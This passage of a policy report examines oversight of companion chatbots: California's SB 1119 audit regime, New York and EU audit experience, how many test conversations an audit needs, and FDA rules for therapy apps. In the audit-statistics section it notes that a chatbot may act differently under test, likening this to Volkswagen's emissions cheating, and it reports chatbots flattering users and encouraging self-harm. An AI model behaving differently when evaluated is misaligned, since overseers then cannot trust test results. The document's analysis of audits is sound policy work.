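A child-safety audit checks whether the operator has the policies and controls that SB 1119 requires and whether it follows them. The auditor can see all the documents reasonably needed for the audit, but the operator can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying. After the first audit, the operator needs another every two years, and also before it releases a modification that its own risk assessment shows to be more dangerous for children.

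The operator hires and pays the auditor, but another new law, AB 1405, is meant to keep the auditor independent. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors will have to register with the state from 2029. They may not check their own work or have a financial interest that would impair their independence. People who worked for the operator on the matter in question must wait 12 months before auditing it. The state can deregister auditors that break the rules.

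SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit rules, one in case AB 1405 passed and one in case it failed. Only the second would have required the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. Because AB 1405 passed, that requirement never takes effect, although the official summary of SB 1119 still mentions it.

If an auditor delivers a report on 1 March 2029, the operator must send the state Attorney General a summary by mid-April, with a company officer's statement that it is accurate, and post a "high-level summary" on its website by 30 May. The Attorney General can get the full report only by requesting it "for cause", and the operator may first remove trade secrets and private information. The Attorney General must keep the report confidential but can use it to enforce the law.

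This arrangement is partly circular, because the Attorney General needs a reason to request the document, and the document is the most likely place to find that reason. The operator's summary or complaints from the public might also provide one. Parents will see only what the operator posts. The confidentiality rule covers the Attorney General's copy, so a family that sues could probably still demand the operator's copy in discovery.

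### Complaints, penalties and lawsuits

Operators that let children use their chatbots must give the public a way to report dangers to children. By 2028 the Attorney General must also set up a system for complaints about companion chatbots. The law doesn't limit it to complaints involving children, so adults should be able to use it too. But nobody has to investigate or answer complaints, or publish how many are received.

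The Attorney General and certain local prosecutors can seek penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. If an operator negligently failed to apply the time limits to 100,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $500 million. The money goes to the prosecutor's office or a state enforcement fund. Among prosecutors, only the Attorney General can ask a court to order a change to the chatbot.

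A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can also sue for compensation, legal fees and a court order. A purely financial loss must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that the state's other AI and privacy bills that session left enforcement to public officials.

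Families can sue over the crisis protocol, the safeguards and reminders, the default settings, the notices that the chatbot is AI, and the 14 kinds of behaviour. They cannot use this right to sue over a missing audit, a careless risk assessment, a faulty age check, the sale of a child's data or the destruction of conversations that the operator should have kept. The last exclusion is hard to defend, because families need those conversations to prove their other claims.

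### What changed before the bill passed

SB 1119 grew out of two earlier attempts. In 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept children away from companion chatbots foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour, saying it could amount to a total ban for minors. The bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure. Other child-safety groups objected to the measure's content and to OpenAI's part in drafting it, and Common Sense Media and OpenAI put it on hold.

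Legislators took up the framework themselves. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2026 analysis, *Companion chatbots*, describes a draft that provided for much more outside scrutiny than the final law does.

| | June 2026 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Every year, once the Attorney General had written rules for them | First by 2029 for existing chatbots, then every two years |
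| Full audit report | Goes to the Attorney General every time | Goes to the Attorney General on request, for cause |
| Public information | Annual report by the Attorney General | Summary by the operator |
| Researchers | Access to anonymised audit data | No special access |
| Alert to a linked parent | Within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm | Required in an imminent crisis only if the operator does not connect the child to a crisis line |
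| Punitive damages | Available | Not mentioned |

A later draft also gave operators a general duty to ensure that their chatbots posed no unreasonable risk to minors, but legislators then removed it (CalMatters, 2026).

Industry groups had pressed for a lighter law. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), an April letter for a business coalition, called the bill "an important step in the right direction" but opposed it unless it was amended. By July the coalition was objecting to duties it considered burdensome and overly prescriptive. Cost to the state may also have mattered. In May, the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) warned that the Attorney General's public report would bring major annual costs. Even Oakland Privacy, a privacy group that wanted a stronger bill overall, had recommended audits every two years.

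Children's advocates also got some of what they wanted. A teachers' union wanted a ban on simulated intimacy, affection and friendship, and two children's groups asked for language from a stricter New York bill. The final law does not ban simulated friendship, but it adds romantic interest and encouragement of emotional reliance to the forbidden behaviour.

OpenAI took part in the negotiations and supported the result. Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic were equally involved, according to an OpenAI spokesperson quoted by Forlini. Her source would not identify the most contentious points, so it is unclear which changes OpenAI obtained. Its support shows that a large operator expects the law to be workable.

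### One family under both laws

In a hypothetical case, Mina Park, a 14-year-old in Sacramento, has linked her account on a popular chatbot to her mother's. In summer 2028 the operator's software detects that Mina is in imminent danger. It offers her a direct connection to a crisis line but does not alert her mother. Mina doesn't use the connection, harms herself and spends a week in hospital.

Once Mina's mother tells the operator what happened, it has to preserve the relevant conversations. She can also request Mina's data under California's privacy law, which SB 1119 leaves intact. The records show that the chatbot discouraged Mina from talking to her school counsellor and that the app let her chat for four hours a night.

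The failure to alert Mina's mother was legal. The missing time limit was a clear breach, because the law sets a default of two hours. The advice about the counsellor is harder to use in court, since one bad reply does not prove that the operator's measures were unreasonable. In either case, the family must also show that the breach led to Mina's injury. If they succeed, they can recover the cost of her treatment and compensation for serious distress. They can also complain to the operator and the Attorney General. The family does not have to wait for an audit.

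Now suppose the same thing happened to Mina's brother Daniel, who is 30. SB 243 entitles him to a crisis protocol, and the offer of a crisis line suggests that the operator had one. The law sets no time limit for him, and neither law forbids the chatbot to discourage him from seeking help. His injury does not require the operator to keep his conversations. He can ask for his own data and complain to the Attorney General, but only a child or parent can sue under SB 1119, even if the operator chose to give all its users the children's protections. Daniel would probably have to bring the same negligence or product claims as the adults now suing OpenAI.

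### Age checks and privacy

Critics of age checks have a strong point. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and an identity document or face scan could tie those conversations to a name. A leak would therefore be worse than one at an online wine shop. Adults who refuse to prove their age may also have to accept a child's settings, including the two-hour limit.

The signal from a phone or computer is much less intrusive because it reveals only an age bracket, but it is also easier to fool. A child who uses a parent's old phone may look like an adult to every app on it. Stricter checks catch more of these children but reduce everyone's privacy. For ordinary use, the bracket signal seems a sensible compromise. The proposed regulations also allow methods that confirm someone is an adult without revealing anything else. A good rule would require operators to offer such a method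 to people who use a browser, and to delete any document or face scan after the check.

### Small companies and parental controls

American Innovators Network opposed the bill, arguing that it would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. The final law partly meets this objection by exempting operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue from audits until 2032. Starting in July 2027, however, these operators must carry out risk assessments and protect children.

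The revenue-based exemption is too broad. Character.AI had more than two million accounts belonging to minors, but its revenue of less than $64 million a year would have exempted it from an audit. The number of children who use a chatbot would be a better test than revenue, perhaps with a simpler audit for companies with little money.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, raised an objection that also applies to large companies. It opposed AB 1405 and a related bill because they create California-only audit rules while national and international standards are still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Duplicate audits would waste money, but SB 1119 reduces the problem by accepting an audit done for another law if its scope is substantially similar.

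Defaults that apply without any action by a parent are worth having, because parental controls alone help only the children whose parents know about the app and set up the controls. Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT suggest that alerts can fail even then. Some people would prefer to leave these settings to parents, who know their children better than a legislature does. A two-hour limit may be too strict for one 17-year-old and too generous for another, and SB 1119 allows for this by letting parents change the defaults.

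### Secret audits and free speech

Operators have good reasons to keep parts of an audit confidential. A full report could reveal trade secrets, private conversations or ways around the safeguards. Staff may also speak more frankly to an auditor if their words will not be published. These reasons do not justify hiding the basic results. An operator could publish how often its alerts failed, which requirements it broke and when it fixed the problem, without revealing how its classifiers work. SB 1119 lets the operator write the public summary and does not specify any figures it must contain.

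The law may also face a First Amendment challenge. The Assembly committee's staff argued that the bill mostly targets messages that would expose a human adult to legal liability if he sent them to a child. That argument fits sexual material and encouragement of self-harm, but not flattery or an invitation to rely on someone for emotional support, which are usually legal. The time limits and crisis referrals look easier to defend because they regulate design more than content. If a court strikes down part of the law, the rest can remain in force.

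### Why adults get less

Oakland Privacy asked legislators to protect all users. Adults can also develop delusions and need help, as the cases of Allan Brooks and Stein-Erik Soelberg suggest.

California could also require audits, preservation of evidence and proper answers to complaints for adult users, since none of these restricts anyone's conversations. The argument for treating adults differently from children applies only to rules that restrict what adults can do, such as a two-hour limit or a ban on romantic conversation. Adults are entitled to make their own choices, including unwise ones, and many would resent such restrictions. Courts would also be more likely to reject them for adults.

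### Other states and the federal government

Eichen and Leong explain that many other states protect minors only when the operator knows, or has reason to know, a user's age. Colorado, like California, requires age estimation, and its rule covers any conversational AI service open to the public. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires crisis protocols for users of all ages but leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general. California is unusual in combining child-safety audits with a right for families to sue.

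Congress could override these laws through pre-emption, the principle that federal law prevails when it conflicts with state law. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked for a draft federal law that would pre-empt many of them, with an exception for child safety. That exception would probably spare most of SB 1119, but SB 243's protections for adults would be more exposed.

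An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law. When Newsom signed the audit bills in September 2026, he and OpenAI were still calling for national AI rules. Later that month, leading AI executives met Trump and endorsed a federal approach based mainly on self-regulation, according to WilmerHale. A voluntary federal scheme does not displace California's laws, so operators still have to prepare for the 2027 deadlines.

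### The six questions under California's two laws

1. Who learns of the harm? The operator, through its own detection or a report from the public. A parent may get an alert. From 2028 the Attorney General will receive complaints too.
2. Who outside examines it? An independent auditor checks the operator's protections for children, with the first audits due by 2029 for large companies. Nobody has to examine an individual complaint.
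3. Who can order a change? A court, at the request of the Attorney General or an injured person with a valid claim. The auditor cannot.
4. Where can the user complain? To the Attorney General, at any age. Operators that allow children must also accept reports of dangers to them.
5. Who pays? The operator, if the injured person proves a breach and the harm it caused. Prosecutors keep the penalties they win.
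6. Who can obtain the evidence? Auditors see internal documents, and the Attorney General can request their full report for cause. Parents can ask for a child's data, and the operator must preserve some conversations after serious self-harm. Adults can request their own data but get no matching duty to preserve it.

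## Audits the law already requires, and what an audit of a chatbot could find

California's first chatbot audits are not due until 2029, but two older laws already make companies hire outside auditors to examine their software. New York City has required audits of hiring tools since July 2023, and the European Union has required yearly audits of its largest online platforms since August 2023. Both laws have produced public reports, and New York's in particular show how an audit can go wrong.

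### New York's audits of hiring software

Many employers use software to score or rank job applicants. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how each sex and racial group fares. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio, which is the women's rate divided by the men's, is 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants about the tool.

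*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that in autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Nobody can tell how many employers broke the law, because the law lets employers decide whether it applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use the same software while only one needs an audit. When the researchers contacted the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

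Employers also had a reason to hide bad results. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, but publishing a low one gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination. Some auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. In the audits the students found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8.

Gerchick's team later collected a larger set of 116 audits, 53% of which had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. But the audits were poor evidence of bias or fairness. Some used invented data, including scores from a random-number generator, and 83% of the audits were missing the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the employer in the example had 50 more applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's success rate would be 40 out of 150, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. A reader of the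 audit could not rule out this worst case.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, caught few of these problems. It reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The State Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 possible cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The Comptroller's December 2025 report called the enforcement "ineffective", and the department accepted most of the recommendations. It has since gained staff, money and a new research division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts tougher enforcement.

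A chatbot law could easily avoid several of these failures. It could define its scope by what a product does, as California's law largely does, rather than by how a company describes the product's use. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend that companies send every audit to a public archive and keep the old ones. California instead leaves the public summaries on the operators' websites.

### Europe's yearly audits of the largest platforms

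The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates each one by name, so companies don't decide for themselves whether the rules apply. A company must assess the risks its designated service creates, including risks to children and to users' mental well-being, and take steps to reduce them. At least once a year, it must also pay an independent organisation to audit its compliance.

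*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that the auditor has to reach "a reasonable level of assurance", an accounting term for high but not absolute confidence. The verdict can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that anything short of "positive" must come with recommended fixes and a timetable. The company then has a month to adopt the fixes or justify doing something else. The Commission receives the full report, and the public gets a version without the confidential parts, which is still much more than California will publish.

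The first reports came out in late 2024 and included some negative verdicts. A few large accountancy firms did much of the auditing. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reports that KPMG audited TikTok and EY audited Facebook and Instagram. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) draws on EY audits of eight other services, including YouTube, Google Search and Snapchat. EU law forbids fees that depend on the result and limits the other work an auditor can do for the same client. Auditors who hope to be rehired still have a reason to be lenient. Platforms also have few other firms to choose from if they want to switch.

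Auditors can also check more easily whether a platform has followed a procedure than whether its design harms people. Goutbeek (2026) observes in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper for a Brussels think tank, that social media still has addictive features even though the Digital Services Act clearly covers it. Regulators have to prove both that a design creates a serious risk and that the company's response is inadequate, and disputes over this can last for years.

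On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, making it the first AI chatbot designated under the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The first platforms' audits appeared about 15 months after their duties began. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's first audit would appear in spring 2028.

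That audit may not cover the conversations that matter most here, because the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ordinary chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but the Commission has not decided. If it decides that chat does not count, auditors could examine how ChatGPT cites news sites without examining how it answers someone in crisis. Approved researchers will be able to request internal data from OpenAI, which may help them study what the audits leave out. Companion apps with fewer than 45 million EU users are exempt from these duties.

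### How an audit of a chatbot would work

An auditor first needs a written standard that defines a failure. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), New York's rules left auditors to work out how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. This made their results hard to compare. Some chatbot failures, such as encouraging self-harm, are easy to define, but the newsletter fathomai concedes that there is no agreed measure of emotional dependency. Until one exists, an auditor could count instances of behaviour that plausibly leads to dependency, such as a chatbot pleading with a user who wants to leave.

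The auditor needs access to the product as users get it, with its memory, filters and age settings switched on. Developer access to the model alone is more convenient but may lack some of the safeguards. The auditor should also see the operator's test results and records of changes to the model, because a public account will not reveal that staff found a problem and did not fix it.

The auditor next needs test conversations, written by people or simulated by another AI model, that cover different ages, illnesses and ways of speaking. Goutbeek cites research suggesting that chatbots trained mostly on English text may be less safe in some of the EU's 24 official languages. Some of the conversations have to be long. When the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds, ChatGPT gave dangerous information about self-harm within two minutes, but its worst answer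 came after 65 minutes. The tests should also include people who are sad or curious but in no danger, to show how often the chatbot turns them away needlessly.

Clinicians should score the conversations without knowing which model or version produced them. At least two should read each difficult case, because OpenAI's experts often disagreed about whether an answer was acceptable. An automated grader can do most of the scoring if clinicians check a sample of both the conversations it passes and those it fails.

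Besides testing what a chatbot might do, an auditor can check the operator's incident records to see what has happened. Oduro (2026), in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, recommends that operators record each risk the system detects and how it responded. She also wants them to report false alarms, missed cases and how long it takes to hand a user over to human help. An auditor could pick 50 serious complaints and trace each one through the company. In a case like Allan Brooks's, this would show whether the complaint reached someone who could change the model.

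The final report should give the number of tests, the failures of each kind, the version tested and a deadline for each fix. The auditor then has to check that the fixes work and repeat the tests when the model changes.

### How many test conversations are enough

Very rare failures are hard to rule out. If a chatbot fails in a fraction *p* of crisis conversations, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly reject any value of *p* for which this chance is less than 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*. An auditor who sees no failures in 300 tests can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100.

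The table applies this rule to the 1.35 million people a week who, OpenAI estimates, show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent when they use ChatGPT. It assumes one such conversation per person.

| Tests with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a week that could still occur |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 13,500 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,350 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 135 |
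| 4.05 million | 1 in 1.35 million | 1 |

One failure in 30,000 tests would raise the limit from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,300. At five minutes per conversation, a clinician would need 2,500 hours to read all 30,000, which is more than a year of full-time work.

An audit can expose a serious weakness with far fewer tests than it would need to certify that a chatbot is safe. Common Sense Media's testers got no parental alerts from more than a dozen newly linked accounts. If 12 of those accounts should each have triggered an alert, the same rule suggests that the system catches at most 3/12, or a quarter, of such cases.

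Even 30,000 clean tests prove less than the table suggests if they aren't independent. Suppose the auditor writes 300 scripts and runs each 100 times. Runs of the same script tend to have similar results. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per script and *ρ* is the correlation between them. If *ρ* were only 0.1, the 30,000 tests would be equivalent to about 2,750 independent ones, and the limit would be roughly 1 in 900.

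When the users are simulated, the limit applies only to conversations like the ones in the test. Suppose 1% of real crisis conversations are of a kind that no script covers, and the chatbot fails in one in 50 of those. It would fail one in 5,000 people in crisis, or 270 a week, and the auditor could run millions of tests without seeing one of these failures. The chatbot may also act differently when tested. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. A language model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone planning it, and recent models sometimes write that a conversation looks like a test.

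An audit's result becomes less reliable as the chatbot is updated. Nobody can run 30,000 tests for every small change, but a short set of tests after each update would probably catch a large rise in failures. If an update raised the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, 300 tests would have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

### Reading real conversations

An auditor could avoid the weaknesses of simulation by examining real conversations. The operator's classifiers have already flagged some of these, but the cases they missed matter most and are hard to find. In the earlier example of 100,000 users, the classifier missed 15 people with signs of suicidal planning, who are among almost 99,000 people it did not flag. An auditor picking at random from that group would have to read the conversations of about 6,600 people, on average, to find one missed case.

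That would be a serious invasion of privacy, since nearly all of those people were in no danger and never agreed to let a stranger read their chats. A better method is to run a second, independently built classifier on the operator's computers. The auditor would read only the conversations on which the two classifiers disagree, with names removed and no copies taken. Some cases would get past both, so the result would still underestimate the number missed. Users could also volunteer their conversations, though volunteers may differ from other users. For an operator with hundreds of millions of users, a small and closely supervised review seems justified, because the alternative is to accept the company's own count.

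### Who should do the checking

California and the EU both let the operator choose and pay its auditor. This spares taxpayers the cost and makes it easier for the auditor to get access, but the auditor depends on the company it is judging. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues reduced this dependence in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Chatbot regulators could do something similar by charging operators a fee and choosing the auditors themselves.

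Government testers have no client to please, and a legislature can give them the power to demand records. They still need skill and a budget, as New York's experience with its hiring law shows. People may also be more alarmed if the government reads their private conversations than if an accounting firm does. Government staff could run the simulated tests and leave the review of real chats to an outside body under strict confidentiality rules.

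The group Fathom wants states to license private verifiers. The state would set a goal, such as no measurable increase in users' emotional dependency, and the verifiers would develop the tests. They could update their methods faster than a legislature can amend a law. Fathom expects competition between verifiers to improve the tests, but operators could just as easily choose the most lenient verifier. The state would need to check the verifiers' work and withdraw licences, which it cannot do well without some expertise of its own.

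Goutbeek proposes public ratings like those of Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars. Before it began in 1997, EU law required only a basic frontal crash test, and buyers could hardly compare cars' safety. Euro NCAP cannot ban a car, but when it gave the Rover 100 one star, demand collapsed and the manufacturer withdrew the model. A later study of real crashes found that the proportion of serious injuries was 23% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars. This is a correlation, and the better-rated cars may have differed in other ways, but there is not yet as much evidence of real-world benefit for any chatbot test.

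Ratings would help parents who are choosing an app for a child. They would help people who gradually start confiding in a work assistant less, because those users never shop for a companion. Raters test from the outside, so they cannot count missed alerts or trace complaints. They also need legal protection, because an operator can close their accounts or forbid testing in its terms of use. Goutbeek would ban companies from obstructing independent safety tests.

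Ratings and audits could support each other. A ratings body can compare many products often and cheaply, while an auditor chosen by the regulator can inspect the records of the largest operators and of any that score badly.

### The White House accord and safety on paper

The largest AI companies have also promised the US government that they will submit to audits, as part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

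Internal controls are a company's procedures for supervising itself, such as rules on who can stop a release and who must be told about a safety problem. They are worth auditing. An auditor could have asked OpenAI, for example, why its testers' doubts did not delay the GPT-4o update that made the chatbot flatter users. But a company with good procedures could pass such an audit while its chatbot kept failing users in crisis. The accord is also voluntary, and it does not address the many smaller companies that run companion apps.

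State laws can also require audits that don't show whether a chatbot is safe. The Illinois General Assembly's *Companion Artificial Intelligence Protection Act*, a bill, provides for an independent audit at least every two years and covers adults as well as children. The operator would publish a "high-level summary" and tell the attorney general each year how often its crisis protocol was triggered. None of these provisions requires the auditor to hold test conversations with the chatbot. An operator with a well-written protocol might satisfy an undemanding auditor even if the protocol often failed.

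A written risk assessment can show a court that the company knew about a danger, which makes it harder for the company to claim ignorance. But a company may also present a weak audit to a jury as proof that it took care. A legislature could reduce that risk by stating that passing an audit is no defence to a claim for injury, and by requiring tests of the chatbot as well as a review of documents.

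### The six questions, when the law requires an audit

1. Who learns of the harm? The auditor may find patterns of harm in tests and incident records, but will seldom learn what happened to a particular person.
2. Who outside examines it? Usually an auditor that the operator chooses. In the EU, the Commission and approved researchers can look too.
3. Who can order a change? Auditors can only recommend one. The Commission can enforce the EU's rules with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer to fix a biased tool.
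4. Where can the user complain? An audit does not give users anywhere to complain. New York has a city helpline, and the EU has separate dispute bodies for some complaints about platforms.
5. Who pays? The operator pays for the audit, but an injured user gets nothing from it.
6. Who can obtain the evidence? The auditor sees internal records, and the public sees a summary or an edited report. An injured person may be able to get the full report by suing.

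## Medical-device law: approval before sale and reports of harm afterwards

Auditors usually examine chatbots that people are already using. The maker of a pacemaker, by contrast, must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that regulates medicines and medical devices, before selling it. Afterwards, the maker must report any deaths and serious injuries it learns the device may have caused. The same law applies to some software, including apps that treat depression, but it covers almost no chatbots.

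### How a device gets to market

US law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, or to affect the body other than chemically. The FDA usually determines this intended use from the maker's claims in advertising and labels, but it can also infer it from the product's design and how the company distributes it, according to the agency's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025).

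The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices, such as bandages, need no review before sale. Class II includes powered wheelchairs, and Class III includes pacemakers. There are three main routes to market:

- **Premarket approval** is for high-risk devices. The maker has to show that its own device is safe and effective.
- **Premarket notification**, or 510(k), is for low- to moderate-risk devices. The maker has to show that its device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale.
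- **De Novo classification** is for new kinds of low- to moderate-risk device that have nothing similar to be compared with.

A therapy chatbot would probably need the De Novo route, or premarket approval if the FDA considered it high-risk. Its maker would also need a clinical trial. Many people in psychiatric trials improve on a placebo, so researchers typically assign participants at random to the real app or a sham version that looks similar but lacks the treatment.

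A device can pass this review without helping much. In 2024 the FDA cleared Rejoyn, a prescription app of lessons and exercises for adults who already take an antidepressant for major depression. In a trial of 386 people, Rejoyn did somewhat better than a sham app on the main measure of symptoms, but the difference could have been due to chance.

### Why most chatbots are not devices

Tens of thousands of mental health apps are on sale. By November 2025 the FDA had authorised fewer than 20 digital devices for mental health, none of which used AI. Most of the other apps avoid review by making no medical claim.

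Congress has excluded software from medical-device rules if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with disease. Under guidance it revised on 6 January 2026, the FDA also does not apply those rules to low-risk "general wellness" products. According to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status tracker that an app company publishes, an app can offer to help with stress under this policy, but not to help treat an anxiety disorder. Finally, the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules against some software that does count as a device, such as an app that offers psychiatric patients a "skill of the day" when they feel anxious.

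Wellness support and treatment are hard to keep separate in a conversation. Slingshot AI offers its chatbot, Ash, to people with stress and relationship problems. At an FDA meeting, the company's psychologist argued that such products carry little risk and that Ash repeatedly tells users it cannot diagnose them. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research group, replied that the two categories overlap and that a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis (FDA, *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary*, 2025). Zuckerman's argument is stronger, because people's reasons for using a chatbot change after they download it and a disclaimer doesn't account for that.

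### The same exercises under two sets of rules

Suppose two people with depression, Ana and Ben, practise the same therapy exercises with a chatbot every evening. Ana's doctor has prescribed an app whose maker sells it as a treatment for depression. Ben uses a general-purpose assistant that runs on the same language model. The FDA has not authorised a chatbot like Ana's, but the table shows how the law would treat one.

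| | Ana's depression app | Ben's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's claim | Treats major depression | Helps with many tasks |
| Evidence before release | A clinical trial, which the FDA reviews | The FDA requires none |
| Medical supervision | A doctor's prescription, in most cases | None |
| Significant updates | Need FDA review, unless an agreed plan covers them | The operator decides |
| Death or serious injury | The maker must report it to the FDA | No duty to tell the FDA |

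Ben arguably needs more protection than Ana, since no doctor is aware of what he is doing. The law also discourages companies from testing a chatbot as a treatment and advertising the results, because a company that does so bears all the costs of device regulation, while a competitor that makes no medical claims can reach the same patients.

Even if a company makes no medical claims, the FDA could try to infer a medical purpose from its chatbot's design, since design can be evidence of intent. A character that introduces itself as a licensed therapist, as one on Character.AI allegedly did, looks much like a medical claim, though the operator might answer that a user created the character. The case for treating ChatGPT as a medical device is weaker. OpenAI knows that many of its users are in distress and trains its models to respond safely, but that training is a precaution. If the FDA treated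 it as proof of medical intent, operators would have a reason to stop doing it.

### The November 2025 meeting

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about generative AI for mental health. The chair said at the start that the panel would not discuss widely available chatbots, so it considered products like Ana's but not ones like Ben's.

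The FDA asked the panel to imagine a prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who have refused therapy. Panel members thought it could help people in rural areas and others with little access to care. They wanted a doctor to examine each patient first and agree on a plan in case symptoms got worse, according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). The app might also have a single button to reach emergency help. The panel was more worried about its use for moderate to severe depression than for mild symptoms. For children, it wanted large trials and a version built for each age group.

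The panel doubted that trials of such devices should use a waiting list as the comparison. The best-known evidence for a therapy chatbot comes from such a trial, of Therabot, which Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth College described to the meeting. Earlier versions, trained on online forums and therapy transcripts, had given unsafe or useless replies, and his team then trained Therabot on therapy conversations written by experts. The trial of 210 adults found large improvements in symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. But people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so some of Therabot's advantage may come from users' expectations or from having something to talk to.

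### What the FDA has done since

| Date | FDA action |
|---|---|
| 8 December 2025 | Announced TEMPO, a pilot for digital health devices |
| January 2026 | Revised its guidance on wellness products and on software that supports clinical decisions |
| 22 July 2026 | Named the first company in TEMPO |
| 30 July 2026 | Cleared Motivista, a prescription app for some symptoms of schizophrenia, which is not a chatbot |
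| 18 August 2026 | Published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices |

None of this amounts to a rule for therapy chatbots. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI. Moen checked the agency's list of 1,614 AI-enabled devices that month and found no generative AI product for a mental health condition. *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, from the consultancy Innolitics, points to UpDoc as a partial exception. The FDA cleared UpDoc in 2025, and its voice agent talks to patients but has a limited role. The FDA also plans guidance on the clinical evidence that digital mental health treatments need, but has set no publication date.

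TEMPO, an FDA pilot, is the most significant change in practice. Companies in the pilot can ask the FDA not to enforce the requirement for authorisation while they collect data from real patients. One of them, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Its patients are on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, and a clinician remains responsible for each of them (Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot*). The FDA plans to admit up to 40 companies, and all must monitor and report how their devices perform (Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*). The FDA accepts less certainty before release in return for closer supervision afterwards. Without a comparison group, though, the data won't show whether patients would have recovered anyway.

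The August discussion paper considers a similar exchange for generative AI devices in general. It suggests judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Since nobody can test every possible conversation, the FDA is also considering a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on the training of doctors. The device would first take standard tests and then have to perform well with patients (Katten, a law firm). The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The FDA describes the paper as a basis for discussion only, and the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

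### The Brookings proposal to regulate by effect

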